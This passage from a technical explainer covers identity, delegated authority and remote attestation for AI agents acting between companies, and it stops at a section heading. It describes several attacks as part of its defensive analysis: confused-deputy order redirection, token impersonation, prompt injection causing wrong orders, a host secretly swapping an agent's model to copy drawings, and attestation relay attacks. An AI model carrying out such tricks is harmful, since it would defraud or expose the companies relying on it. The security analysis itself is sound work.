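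OpenID Federation began as a way to connect login services. Version 1.1 separates the general method for establishing trust from the parts specific to logins, so that other protocols can use it, according to a co-author's blog, self-issued. B could use this method to establish trust in A's keys, while A's own short-lived certificates continue to name each running agent. The OpenID Foundation reports that nine implementations took part in a hands-on test in Amsterdam in February 2026. The test is good evidence that different makers' software can work together, but little evidence of how a federation would cope with a dishonest member.

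#### Credentials that the agent carries

A decentralised identifier is a name whose owner can prove control of it with a private key, without an account at a central provider. The matching public key may be on the owner's website or in a public ledger, depending on the type of identifier. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to anyone. Organisation A could sign one stating that a certain agent buys parts for it, and the agent could present this to B, C or a supplier that A has never dealt with.

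KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, builds on both. The identity company Vouched donated the design to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. The foundation's announcement, *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), says the design allows checks between organisations "without requiring prior coordination between parties". B can check the signature this way, but still needs some reason to believe that the identifier belongs to the manufacturer A. The announcement describes early demonstrations in which agents bought goods for consumers, but gives no figures on failures or fraud. It also sets out three levels of conformance. The lowest accepts existing kinds of identifier and token, so a product can meet it without using decentralised identifiers.

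#### Signed descriptions and registries

B can sign the A2A Agent Card that describes its sales agent, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the signature protects only the card's integrity. An impostor can copy a genuine card, including its signature, and show it to A, so A's agent also has to check that whoever answers holds a key belonging to B.

A registry collects such descriptions so that companies can search them. If its operator checks who owns each entry, the registry helps with identity as well as discovery. It then has much the same power as a common anchor, because a false entry could send every searcher to an impostor.

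| Method | Where it fits best | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange of keys | A few long-standing partners | People must handle every key change | Established practice, no new standard needed |
| SPIFFE federation | Regular partners whose keys change often | Still needs a link for each pair | Stable specification |
| WIMSE | Agents spread over many kinds of system | Unfinished | Drafts; the one by Salowey and colleagues expires on 7 January 2027 unless renewed |
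| OpenID Federation | Large groups that accept the same operator | The anchor's power | Final: version 1.0 in February 2026, version 1.1 after a vote that ended on 5 May |
| Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | Companies with no earlier contact | B must decide which issuers to believe | Standards of the World Wide Web Consortium; KYA-OS still in development |
| Signed cards and registries | Finding an agent and reading its skills | A copied card still passes | Card signatures are an optional part of A2A |

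Organisations can combine these methods. A could appear in a registry, join a federation through its trade association and still exchange keys directly with B, its largest supplier.

### What a common anchor saves, and what it can do

If n companies all deal with one another and exchange keys in pairs, each has n − 1 partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so

number of links = n(n − 1) / 2

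Under direct exchange, 50 companies need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 links. With a common anchor, each company needs one link, or 50 in all. A 51st company would have to set up 50 links under direct exchange but only one with the anchor.

But few industries are so tightly connected. If each of the 50 companies trades with only five others, direct exchange takes 50 × 5 / 2 = 125 links. The anchor's saving then falls from about 96% to 60%, and software that updates keys automatically makes each remaining link easier to maintain.

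This saving has to be weighed against the damage a bad anchor can do. A thief who steals A's issuing key can pose as A to the other 49 companies, but one who steals the anchor's key can pose as any of the 50 to each of the other 49, which makes 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible deceptions. The anchor's operator could do the same. It can also refuse a new member, or remove an existing one and so cut it off from every partner that relies on the anchor alone. A small competitor has reason to worry about this if a few large manufacturers control the association.

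Companies can reduce their dependence on the anchor. B can remember which keys A used before and phone A if the anchor presents different ones. It can also exchange keys directly with the few customers that place the largest orders. Hedberg and colleagues allow a company to belong to more than one federation, so B could require A's keys to match at two anchors before it accepts a large order. Connecting all 50 companies to two anchors takes 100 links. If each anchor has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance of both being compromised in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A shared supplier would make that chance much higher, as with the two carriers at D.

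SPIFFE lets one domain serve another domain's keys, but discourages long chains of domains doing this, because an attacker who takes over one domain can replace the keys of the next.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to work out how existing methods apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a concept paper, proposes a project to demonstrate these methods with commercially available products. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE.

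The first project will focus on agents inside a business, where the owner has more control. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages could cover public-facing agents and those of individuals. A could therefore expect help managing its own purchasing agent, but B would get much less help deciding how to respond when an agent from an unknown company asks for a quote.

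*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. One came from SpruceID (2026), an identity company, which wants agents to authenticate cryptographically and their owners to manage the keys centrally. In a blog post about its response, SpruceID adds that an agent's identity should last and be bound to the organisation, while its permissions should expire when the task ends. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) gives the view of the password manager company 1Password, which treats agent identity as a set of separate problems, including enrolment and authentication. Both companies agree that agents need proper identities, which is unsurprising because they sell products in this field.

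In its first blog post on the responses, published on 27 August 2026, NIST argues that every agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it, and that companies should build on the standards they already have. Several readers objected in the comments. One, from the company Hushmesh, argued that existing standards leave out much of what an identity depends on, such as the people who run the issuing system and manage its keys. When agents of several companies work together, each company relies on all the others' arrangements. The objection is sound, because B's check of A's certificate is only as reliable as A's identity service, but it doesn't show that B would be better off without the check.

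Another commenter, from the company Atsign, preferred each agent to create its own key on the machine where it runs, so that nobody has to copy secrets around. The certificate arrangement described above combines this approach with SpruceID's central management. Each copy of A's agent creates its own private key, and A's central service decides which copies get a certificate.

In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. NIST had announced it in August as an account of the principles behind durable agent systems. The demonstration project was still being planned when Galluzzo was due to present it on 10 November, so companies connecting their agents now have advice from NIST but no tested example to copy.

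### The people behind the agents

Identifying agents can also expose the people who use them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. This request reveals far more than a list of visited airline websites would. If the agent presents the same identifier everywhere, the airline, the hotel and anyone who buys their data can combine what they know about that person.

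The risk is smaller when A orders parts, but it remains. A certificate that includes the buyer's name lets B and C see who handles which purchases, and perhaps when that person works. Agent names can also reveal business secrets. A supplier that receives requests from `a.example/battery-project/buyer` can infer that A has a battery project.

One reply is that B rarely needs to know who the person is. Flanagan notes that an agent can prove it has authority without revealing who gave it. A can put its own name and an arbitrary number in the certificate, and note in its own records which buyer the number refers to. If a dispute arises, A can look up who assigned the task. This also meets SpruceID's requirement that every agent's authority lead back to a responsible legal person, since A, as a company, is a legal person.

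A login can also give a website a different identifier for the same user at each visit, which makes it harder to follow the user from one visit to the next. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved a standard for such logins in September 2026 (OpenID Foundation, *OpenID Connect Ephemeral Subject Identifier 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). A delivery address or an unusual request can still reveal who the user is.

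Consumers' agents are a harder case, because no company stands between the user and the shop. A shop can build up a profile of the user if the agent keeps the same identifier, but can't recognise an agent that keeps placing fraudulent orders if the identifier changes every time. An intermediary could hold the user's real name and disclose it only in a dispute, but it would then know about everything the agent does. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises comments that stress accountability. The groups that submitted them want lasting logs and clear attribution of each action, and expect trust in purchases by agents to erode without them.

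Flanagan starts by asking why a service wants to identify an agent. A service may need a traceable name to settle who pays for a mistake, but to offer the agent a more convenient format, it only needs to know that it is dealing with an agent. Some services also have a commercial motive, since an agent that compares prices never sees their advertisements. For an ordinary parts order, B can make do with A's name, a number for the running copy of its agent and proof that A authorised the purchase.

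## Handing over limited authority

A's certificate lets B identify the agent that sent an order, but not check whether A authorised the order. So A's buyer has to give the agent only as much authority as the task requires, in a form that B can check. B's agent then needs its own authority to have C deliver what A ordered.

### The confused deputy

A program with wide powers can do harm when it takes instructions from someone who lacks those powers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users who ran a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which held Tymshare's billing records too. One user named the billing file as the output file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

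The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would have none to give for the billing records.

B's sales agent is in the compiler's position because it can change any customer's order. Suppose another customer, E, sends it a request, signed under E's real name, to redirect A's order 7731 to a new warehouse. The agent passes the change to B's order system with its own credential. The order system confirms that the sales agent may change orders, and A's parts go to E without anyone having stolen a key.

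*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft list of requirements, separates two checks that B's order system should make: whether the sales agent may change orders at all, and whether the customer it is acting for may change this order. B's system can't make the second check unless the request identifies the customer.

### Why the buyer's own token should stay at A

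A tempting fix is to send the buyer's token with the order, so that everyone can see whom the request is for. A's buyer logs in and gives the resulting token to the purchasing agent, which forwards it to B's agent, which forwards it to C's.

But the same token may let the buyer read supplier contracts and approve invoices. C's booking agent and its host, D, would now both hold it. A thief at D could approve a false invoice in A's own systems, and A's records would show that the buyer did it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, because whoever receives the token can't distinguish its holder from the buyer. According to Otsuka and colleagues, developers let agents replay a person's token because OAuth assumes that the person is present and that a single program calls a single service, whereas agents work long after the person has left and call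 several services in a row.

With delegation, by contrast, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the user and the agent. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends such "on behalf of" tokens, with a separate field for each.

### Exchanging the token at each step

Token exchange is the OAuth method for getting a delegated token. An agent sends an authorisation server the token it holds and, if needed, proof of its own identity. It also specifies where and for what purpose it wants to use the new token. The server can refuse, or issue a token with less authority.

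B's systems don't accept tokens from A's server, so an exchange between companies takes two stages. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set them out. For the parts order, the whole sequence would be:

1. A's buyer assigns the task, and A's authorisation server issues token 1 to the purchasing agent.
2. The agent presents token 1 to the same server and asks for access to B. The server checks that the request stays within token 1 and signs a grant, a short-lived document addressed to B's authorisation server.
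3. B's server checks A's signature on the grant, applies B's own rules and issues token 2. The purchasing agent sends it to B's sales agent with the order.
4. The sales agent presents token 2 to B's server and gets a grant addressed to C's server.
5. C's server checks B's signature and issues token 3, which the sales agent uses to book the lorry.

| Token | Recipient | Original principal | Acting agent | Permitted action | Expires |
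|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's authorisation server | A's buyer, no. 4417 | A's purchasing agent | Order parts for up to €20,000 and have them delivered to A's plant | 17:00 |
| 2 | B's sales agent | A's buyer, no. 4417 | A's purchasing agent | Place one order for up to €18,000, for delivery to A's plant | 10:15 |
| 3 | C's booking agent | A's buyer, no. 4417 | B's sales agent, acting for A's purchasing agent | Book delivery of that order to A's plant | 10:10 |

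Token 2 contains B's quoted price of €18,000 rather than the buyer's real limit, which B could use to push up the price. Schwenkschuster and colleagues let each server remove details that the next company doesn't need. Token 3 doesn't permit anyone to spend A's money on freight. B pays C under B's own authority, which C has to check separately. This separation keeps the sales agent from mixing up two sources of authority, the way Tymshare's compiler did.

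The recipient field also limits where a grant can be used. If A's server addressed a grant to both B and C, B could present it to C and obtain access that A meant for its own agent. Schwenkschuster and colleagues therefore recommend one recipient per grant. They also advise B's server not to issue refresh tokens to A's agent, because the agent could use them to keep renewing its access after A had withdrawn the task.

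A thief who copies a grant can still use it before the real agent does. To reduce this risk, the grant in the draft's example lasts 60 seconds, and B's server can accept each grant only once and require the agent to prove its identity. A's server needs a similar check. Jones and colleagues warn that without one, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

### Each step may only narrow

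If scope(k) is the set of actions that token k permits, every exchange should satisfy two conditions:

scope(k+1) ⊆ scope(k)

expiry(k+1) ≤ expiry(k)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If each step obeys the rule, token 3 can't permit anything that token 1 doesn't, however many agents are between them. A request from B's agent to deliver the parts to E's warehouse would fail, because token 2 covers delivery only to A's plant. The buyer's original task must also include delivery, or booking the lorry would break the rule.

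The expiry condition is a problem for slow work. If B has to make the parts first, it may not book the lorry until Thursday, long after token 2 has expired. A could issue a separate token that covers only the delivery and lasts all week, but a thief would have more time to use it. Or B could ask A's agent for fresh authority on Thursday, but this would delay the booking if A's agent didn't answer.

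Software can apply the rule only if it knows which permissions include which others. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that this depends on the field of business. A may think that permission to place an order doesn't include changing the delivery address later, while B's system treats both as "manage orders". Schwenkschuster and colleagues require the companies to agree on what the permissions mean but don't define a format for them.

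The subset rule alone doesn't cap total spending. Suppose A's purchasing agent has a €20,000 limit, creates two sub-agents and gives each a token for up to €20,000. Both tokens obey the rule, yet together the sub-agents can spend €40,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrowing a token offline can't settle which of two holders may spend what remains. A could split the limit into €12,000 and €8,000, but then neither sub-agent could buy a €13,000 part, even if the other spent nothing. Alternatively, A could keep a running balance and have each sub-agent reserve money before it orders, but then every purchase would need a reply from A.

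Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read documents and send email, and can therefore send confidential documents to an outsider. An agent at A that may read supplier contracts and write to suppliers could reveal to B what B's competitors charge. Narrowing permissions also doesn't help if a prompt injection leads the agent to order €18,000 worth of the wrong parts, since the order is within its limits.

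### Tokens that a holder can restrict alone

Token exchange needs an authorisation server for every new token. Some other designs let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, do this with HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key as input. Suppose B issues A's agent a macaroon for placing orders, and the agent wants to give a sub-agent a weaker version. K is B's secret key:

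s₀ = HMAC(K, "place orders")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "bearings only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 10:15")

A's agent receives the text "place orders" and s₀ from B. It adds the two restrictions, computes s₂, and gives the sub-agent the full text and s₂ but not s₀ or s₁. The sub-agent can add another restriction by computing s₃. It can't remove "until 10:15", because it would need s₁, which nobody can practically work out from s₂. When the order arrives, B recomputes the sequence from K and compares the final value with the one sent with the order.

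This works well when the same company issues and checks the token, but badly for a chain from A to C, because C would need A's secret key to check the token and could then use that key to make unrestricted tokens in A's name.

Biscuit, a later design, uses digital signatures instead, so C needs only A's public key. Each holder adds a signed block of restrictions written in the logic language Datalog. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds an identity protocol for agents on Biscuit. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. In a trial with agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, under 0.1% of the total time. These figures suggest that speed is no reason to avoid signed chains. The protocol also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but this is weaker evidence that it would stop attacks Prakash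 did not think of.

*InterSAGE* (2026) objects that every company on the route would have to run a Datalog engine. It proposes signing a fixed set of permissions at the start and taking the intersection at each step. The intersection keeps only permissions that appear in both sets, so no step can add permissions.

A checker also has to confirm that the links belong together. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a valid chain as one that starts with a person. The receiver of each link must be the sender of the next, and each link must contain the hash of the one before. The hash would stop B from attaching its delivery request to another of A's orders. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the checker works back from the newest link to the first. At every link, it checks the signature, the narrowing and whether anyone has revoked the permission, and it never relies on an earlier check.

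This evidence reduces privacy. If C checks every link back to A, it may also see the price and limits that a server would have removed during a token exchange.

### Access through a shared login provider

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts identity chaining to applications that already rely on the same login provider, a pattern known as cross-app access. If A's staff use one provider to log in to their email and calendar services, an agent in one service can ask the provider for a grant to use the other on an employee's behalf. The service that receives the grant still decides what access to give.

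The employee doesn't have to click "Allow", and the company's administrators decide which applications may connect. In an ordinary OAuth connection, the two applications communicate directly and the connection isn't visible to the login provider. If both sides had supported this kind of administrator control, Vercel's administrators could have had a chance to refuse one employee's connection to Context.ai.

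The method is less useful for the parts order because each grant works at only one receiving server, so B couldn't reuse A's grant at C. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to carry evidence of the chain to the next service without a new login, mainly for services that share a provider. Grants under the original method also have no agreed way to identify the agent separately from the user. Parecki and colleagues leave this to later extensions and warn that a program could exaggerate an agent's authority by combining the agent's token with a valid but unrelated user token.

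| Design | Who narrows the authority | Whom the last receiver relies on | Best use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with identity chaining | Each company's authorisation server | The previous company's server | Companies that have exchanged keys | Token exchange is a standard; identity chaining has approval |
| Identity assertion grant | The login provider and the receiving service | The shared login provider | One company's staff and agents across several applications | Working group draft |
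| Macaroons | The holder | Itself, as the issuer | Sub-agents calling the company that issued the token | Established design |
| Biscuit | The holder | The signers of all the links | Chains through several companies | Usable software; the agent protocols built on it are research proposals |

### Chains longer than one hop

With token 3, C has B's signature on a grant that mentions A's buyer, but nothing that A signed. An intruder who controlled B's authorisation server could therefore invent both the buyer and the order.

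The token exchange standard has a field for the acting agent, which can contain a list of earlier agents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that this list records who acted but not the limits each agent was given. The authorisation server also fills in the list without a signature from the agent that delegated the task. Prasad (2026) adds that the standard includes earlier agents for information only, and doesn't define how to preserve or check the path from one exchange to the next.

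Task descriptions can also lose detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that summarise the user's task and give sub-agents only part of it. If A's buyer asks for delivery to the dock with a crane and B's agent shortens this to "A's plant", the lorry may go to the wrong gate even though token 3 is valid. The review finds that a few early proposals agree on preserving the chain, narrowing the authority at each hop, tying it to one task and keeping evidence. There is still no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for software while keeping it understandable to people.

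One answer to C's problem is a signature from the person who started the chain. South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three tokens, one identifying the user, one identifying the agent and a delegation token that links them. The user signs the delegation token, which sets limits and an expiry time and can include a summary of the goal. If B forwarded such a token, C could check it with the buyer's public key instead of relying on B's word.

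The OAuth working group has since settled how a request crosses from one company to the next. DeCock (2026) reports in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* that this method, identity chaining, was approved over the summer and by 21 August was awaiting publication as a proposed standard. The group has not agreed on a way to prove a whole chain. Its June 2026 charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (IETF, 2026), lists agents that act across several organisations as work to be done.

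At a meeting that month, George Fletcher, a participant, counted 32 agent-related drafts in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Bjorn Hjelm complained that he was seeing solutions without agreement on the problem. Pieter Kasselman, a co-author of the identity chaining specification, distinguished quick improvements to existing systems from changes that could take nearly a decade. The IETF's July agenda still listed agent authorisation under "use cases and gap analysis".

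Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company check such a chain without contacting the company where it began. A, B and C can avoid the problem because there are only three of them. A can sign the delivery instruction and let B pass it on, and C can check the signature with a public key it got directly from A. A can also forbid further delegation, so that C's agent can't hand the job to a subcontractor. *Overlaying Governance* expresses this limit as a maximum length K, where K = 0 allows no onward delegation and K = 1 allows one more step.

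### Asking each time or approving in advance

If A's buyer had to confirm every order, a tricked agent could do little alone, but checking could take too long. If A's agent places 300 orders a day and each takes two minutes to check, the buyer would need ten hours, and would probably stop reading carefully well before the end. If only orders above €5,000 need approval, and these are 5% of the 300, the buyer has 15 to check, which takes half an hour. A tricked agent could then split an €18,000 order into four of €4,500 to avoid approval, so the threshold should also apply to the day's total with each supplier.

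Otsuka and colleagues describe CIBA, an OpenID Foundation standard that lets a buyer use one device, such as a phone, to approve a request that an agent started on another.

B also needs to know that the approval happened. Often the agent asks its user a question on the user's own screen, and the receiving company can't check the answer. DeCock describes an early draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, in which the receiving company starts the approval process. For example, when an agent tries to transfer $5,000, the bank's system refuses and returns a signed description of the transfer. The agent must pass this unchanged to an authorisation server, which finds the right person to approve it. After approval, the server issues a token for that exact transfer, and the agent tries again, so a tricked agent can't show the person a harmless payment and send a different one. A draft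 by Parecki (2026) deals with the related problem of grants that skip the user's approval, and includes high-risk transactions among its uses.

For longer chains, Reece adds that an agent passing on authority may make the approval requirement stricter but may not remove it, and that each approval should work only once. Even then, a signed approval proves which description the system committed to, but not that the person read or understood it. For very large orders, A could require approval from two of three managers, a form of group delegation that *Overlaying Governance* includes in its model.

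### What a payment mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. When the agent asks for approval, the user signs a cart mandate after seeing the specific goods and their price. For approval in advance, an intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent will make later, when the user isn't there.

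Suppose A's buyer signs a cart mandate to buy 400 bearings from B for €18,000. B can check that the buyer's key signed those terms and that nobody has changed them since. With an intent mandate for "suitable bearings, up to €20,000, by Friday", B can check the signature, the limit and the date, but its software has to assess whether the bearings are suitable. Neither mandate proves that A has the money.

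Card networks start from a different problem. Online shops can't easily tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's program. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, requires approved agents to sign their requests, so a shop can check that a request came from a recognised agent and was meant for that shop. The signature alone doesn't show what the cardholder asked the agent to buy, so a shop that wants protection against complaints also needs evidence of the cardholder's instructions.

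If A later refuses to pay B, the useful evidence depends on the complaint:

| A's complaint | What the dispute would turn on |
|---|---|
| The buyer never authorised a purchase | Whether the buyer's key signed the mandate, and who else could use that key |
| The agent bought the wrong bearings | Whether the terms of the mandate cover them |
| The agent paid twice | Whether the mandate allowed one payment, and whether anyone recorded it as used |
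| Someone tricked the agent | What the agent read before it ordered, which the mandate doesn't contain |
| The parts never arrived | C's delivery records |

The card network's rules or the contract between the companies determine who bears the loss. A precise mandate leaves the companies less to argue about. If the mandate contains the part number, A and B can compare that number with the invoice, but if it contains only the word "suitable", they have to establish what the buyer meant and what B's agent could reasonably have understood.

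## Checking what the other side's agent is running

Suppose A wants a quote for a custom bearing and has to send B's sales agent a confidential drawing. Overnight, someone at D, which hosts the agent, has swapped its model for a cheaper one and added an instruction to copy every drawing to an outside address. The agent still presents a valid certificate and its signature still passes A's check, because the certificate covers only the agent's name and key, and neither has changed.

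Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container but not the content. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compromised computer can also keep presenting its valid certificate. The agent's behaviour may not reveal the swap either. In a simulation, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) replaced an agent's model, and the new model did the job. To detect the change, A needs attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware, software and configuration behind B's agent.

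### From challenge to decision

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF document also known as RFC 9334, divide the work into roles. When A checks B, these could be:

| Role | Who fills it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine at D that runs B's sales agent | Signed measurements of itself (the evidence) |
| Endorser | The maker of the machine's processor | Confirmation that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip |
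| Reference value provider | B | The approved measurements (reference values) |
| Verifier | V, a testing company that A trusts | A signed verdict on the evidence |
| Relying party | A | The decision whether to send the drawing |

A could also do V's job itself. The check then runs as follows:

1. A's software sends B's agent a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The machine measures what it is running, which means computing hashes. At start-up, each layer hashes the next before running it, from the firmware (the chip's built-in software) through the operating system to the agent's program, instructions and model files.
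3. The chip signs the measurements and the challenge with a key that ordinary software can't read.
4. A forwards this evidence to V. V checks the signature, the endorsement and the challenge, and compares the measurements with B's reference values.
5. V signs a result, such as "approved agent, firmware one update behind".
6. A applies its own rules to the result. It might accept a price from this machine but not send it the drawing until D updates the firmware.

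The challenge prevents D from presenting last month's evidence again, but it proves only that the signature is recent. If the machine measured the agent's instructions on Monday and someone edited them on Tuesday, evidence signed on Wednesday would still describe the old instructions. The machine therefore has to measure the instructions again whenever the agent loads them. Mihalcea and colleagues also want fresh evidence immediately before a high-impact action, such as a payment. Even then, someone could change the agent between the check and the action, and the researchers know of no current system that prevents this.

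Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement a background check. In their passport model, B's machine gets its result from V in advance and shows it to each customer. V then doesn't have to be reachable when an order arrives, and it doesn't learn which companies are dealing with each other. But if B can reuse a result for an hour, A may be relying on information up to an hour old.

Even perfect evidence shows only how the agent is configured. A prompt injection leaves every approved hash unchanged, and Otsuka and colleagues note that protected hardware will still run an agent that an attacker has hijacked this way. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also calls for evidence of an agent's capabilities, because knowing that the agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough.

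### Evidence from the wrong machine

An intruder can sometimes pass these checks with another machine's evidence. Suppose the intruder has copied the private key of B's certificate and diverts A's connection to a computer, X. A sends its challenge to X, which forwards it to B's genuine machine. That machine returns properly signed evidence, and X passes it to A. The challenge and the measurements are correct, so A sends the drawing to X. A notices nothing because X also forwards A's requests to the real agent and returns the answers. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack an endpoint-substitution relay.

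To prevent this, the evidence has to belong to one connection. The program on B's genuine machine generates a new key pair and includes the public key in what the chip signs:

signed data = measurements ‖ H(challenge ‖ connection's public key)

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces of data are joined end to end. A continues only if the responder proves that it holds the matching private key. X can forward the evidence but doesn't have that key.

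This protection depends on the new private key staying secret. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that all seven allowed relays. In their model, the attacker can learn the temporary private key, for instance because faulty software generated a predictable one. This assumption is demanding but reasonable to test, because the chip signs whatever public key the program supplies and can't check whether the private key is safe.

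Sardar and colleagues recommend opening the connection first, then tying the evidence to a secret that only the two ends of that connection share. X's connections to A and to the genuine machine would have different secrets, so evidence made for one would fail on the other. Gu and colleagues instead propose TLSLatch, which attests that the server's key for each connection originated in protected hardware and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

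The flaw affected working products. The researchers first reported it to a vendor in October 2025, and it entered the public register of security flaws in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In September, Privasys, one of the affected developers, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable. *TLS and TEEs*, a response by Cocos AI, another affected developer, identifies the Meta service as Private Processing. Sardar (2026) notes that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed that service extensively, but without formal methods such as ProVerif.

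There is no agreed standard yet. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, an IETF draft from July 2026, compares attestation before, during and after the handshake and collects the working group's opinions. Until the group decides, A should ask B which method its product uses.

### When both sides want evidence

B may want evidence from A before revealing a confidential price or design. In mutual attestation, each side shows the other its evidence, but one side has to go first, before it has checked its partner. Birkholz and colleagues say that one side's evidence must therefore be safe to show to an untrusted party. Evidence can reveal the type of processor, the firmware version and the software in use, and an attacker who learns that B's firmware is out of date knows which weaknesses to try.

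It makes sense for B to go first. Its sales agent deals with many customers, so B has to prepare evidence it can show to people it barely knows.

| Step | What happens | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both agents present certificates and open an encrypted connection | The companies' names and the agents' numbers |
| 2 | B's agent answers A's challenge | B's processor type, firmware version and software hashes |
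| 3 | If B's evidence passes, A's agent answers B's challenge | The same details about A |
| 4 | If A's evidence passes, A sends the drawing and B sends its price | The confidential material |

If B's evidence fails, A has revealed little more than its name. Both companies can reveal less to each other by sending their evidence to V and sharing only V's signed result. V then knows the details of both systems, so either company may ask V to attest V's own system before sending it any evidence.

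For an ordinary order of catalogue parts, B has little reason to ask for A's evidence. B needs to know that A authorised the purchase, and A's signed authority shows this regardless of which model A's agent uses. Attestation is more useful when a company is about to hand over something it can't take back, such as the drawing.

### Three strengths of evidence

The evidence can come from the host's own software, a security chip or a trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to that program.

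| Source of the evidence | What it can detect | Whom A still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own software | A change that the host reports honestly | B, D and anyone else who can alter the reporting software |
| A security chip | A change to the software or files measured at start-up | The chip's maker, the authors of the code that measures first, and D's administrators once the agent is running |
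| A trusted execution environment covering processor and accelerator | A change to the measured program or model, even by D's administrators | The makers of both chips, the authors of the approved software, and anyone with physical access to the machine |

Nguyen and Husain's released software uses reports from the host. Before an agent contacts another company, its owner's certificate service writes the approved model, tools and a hash of the instructions into the agent's identity token. Each request then includes a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiving organisation compares with the token. This would catch an employee at B who changed the model without approval, but not an intruder with full control of the machine at D, because a compromised host can falsify its report, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge.

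A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores hashes while the machine starts and signs them later. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the TPM doesn't take these measurements itself, so it depends on other components to supply correct ones. Once the machine is running, D's administrators can still read the agent's memory, including A's drawing.

A trusted execution environment encrypts that memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-made computer that shares a physical server with others. But large models usually run on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor, so the drawing also passes through the accelerator's memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this technology, explains that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator extends the protection to that memory. NVIDIA says such hardware can eliminate implicit trust in the host.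 This is a fair description for D's remote administrators, but A has to trust NVIDIA instead.

The survey adds that external tools and services are outside the protected boundary. If B's agent sends the drawing to a model that another company hosts, B's evidence covers the program that sent it, but not what happens to the drawing afterwards. Agents on the same server are easier to include. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity.

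### Someone with access to the hardware

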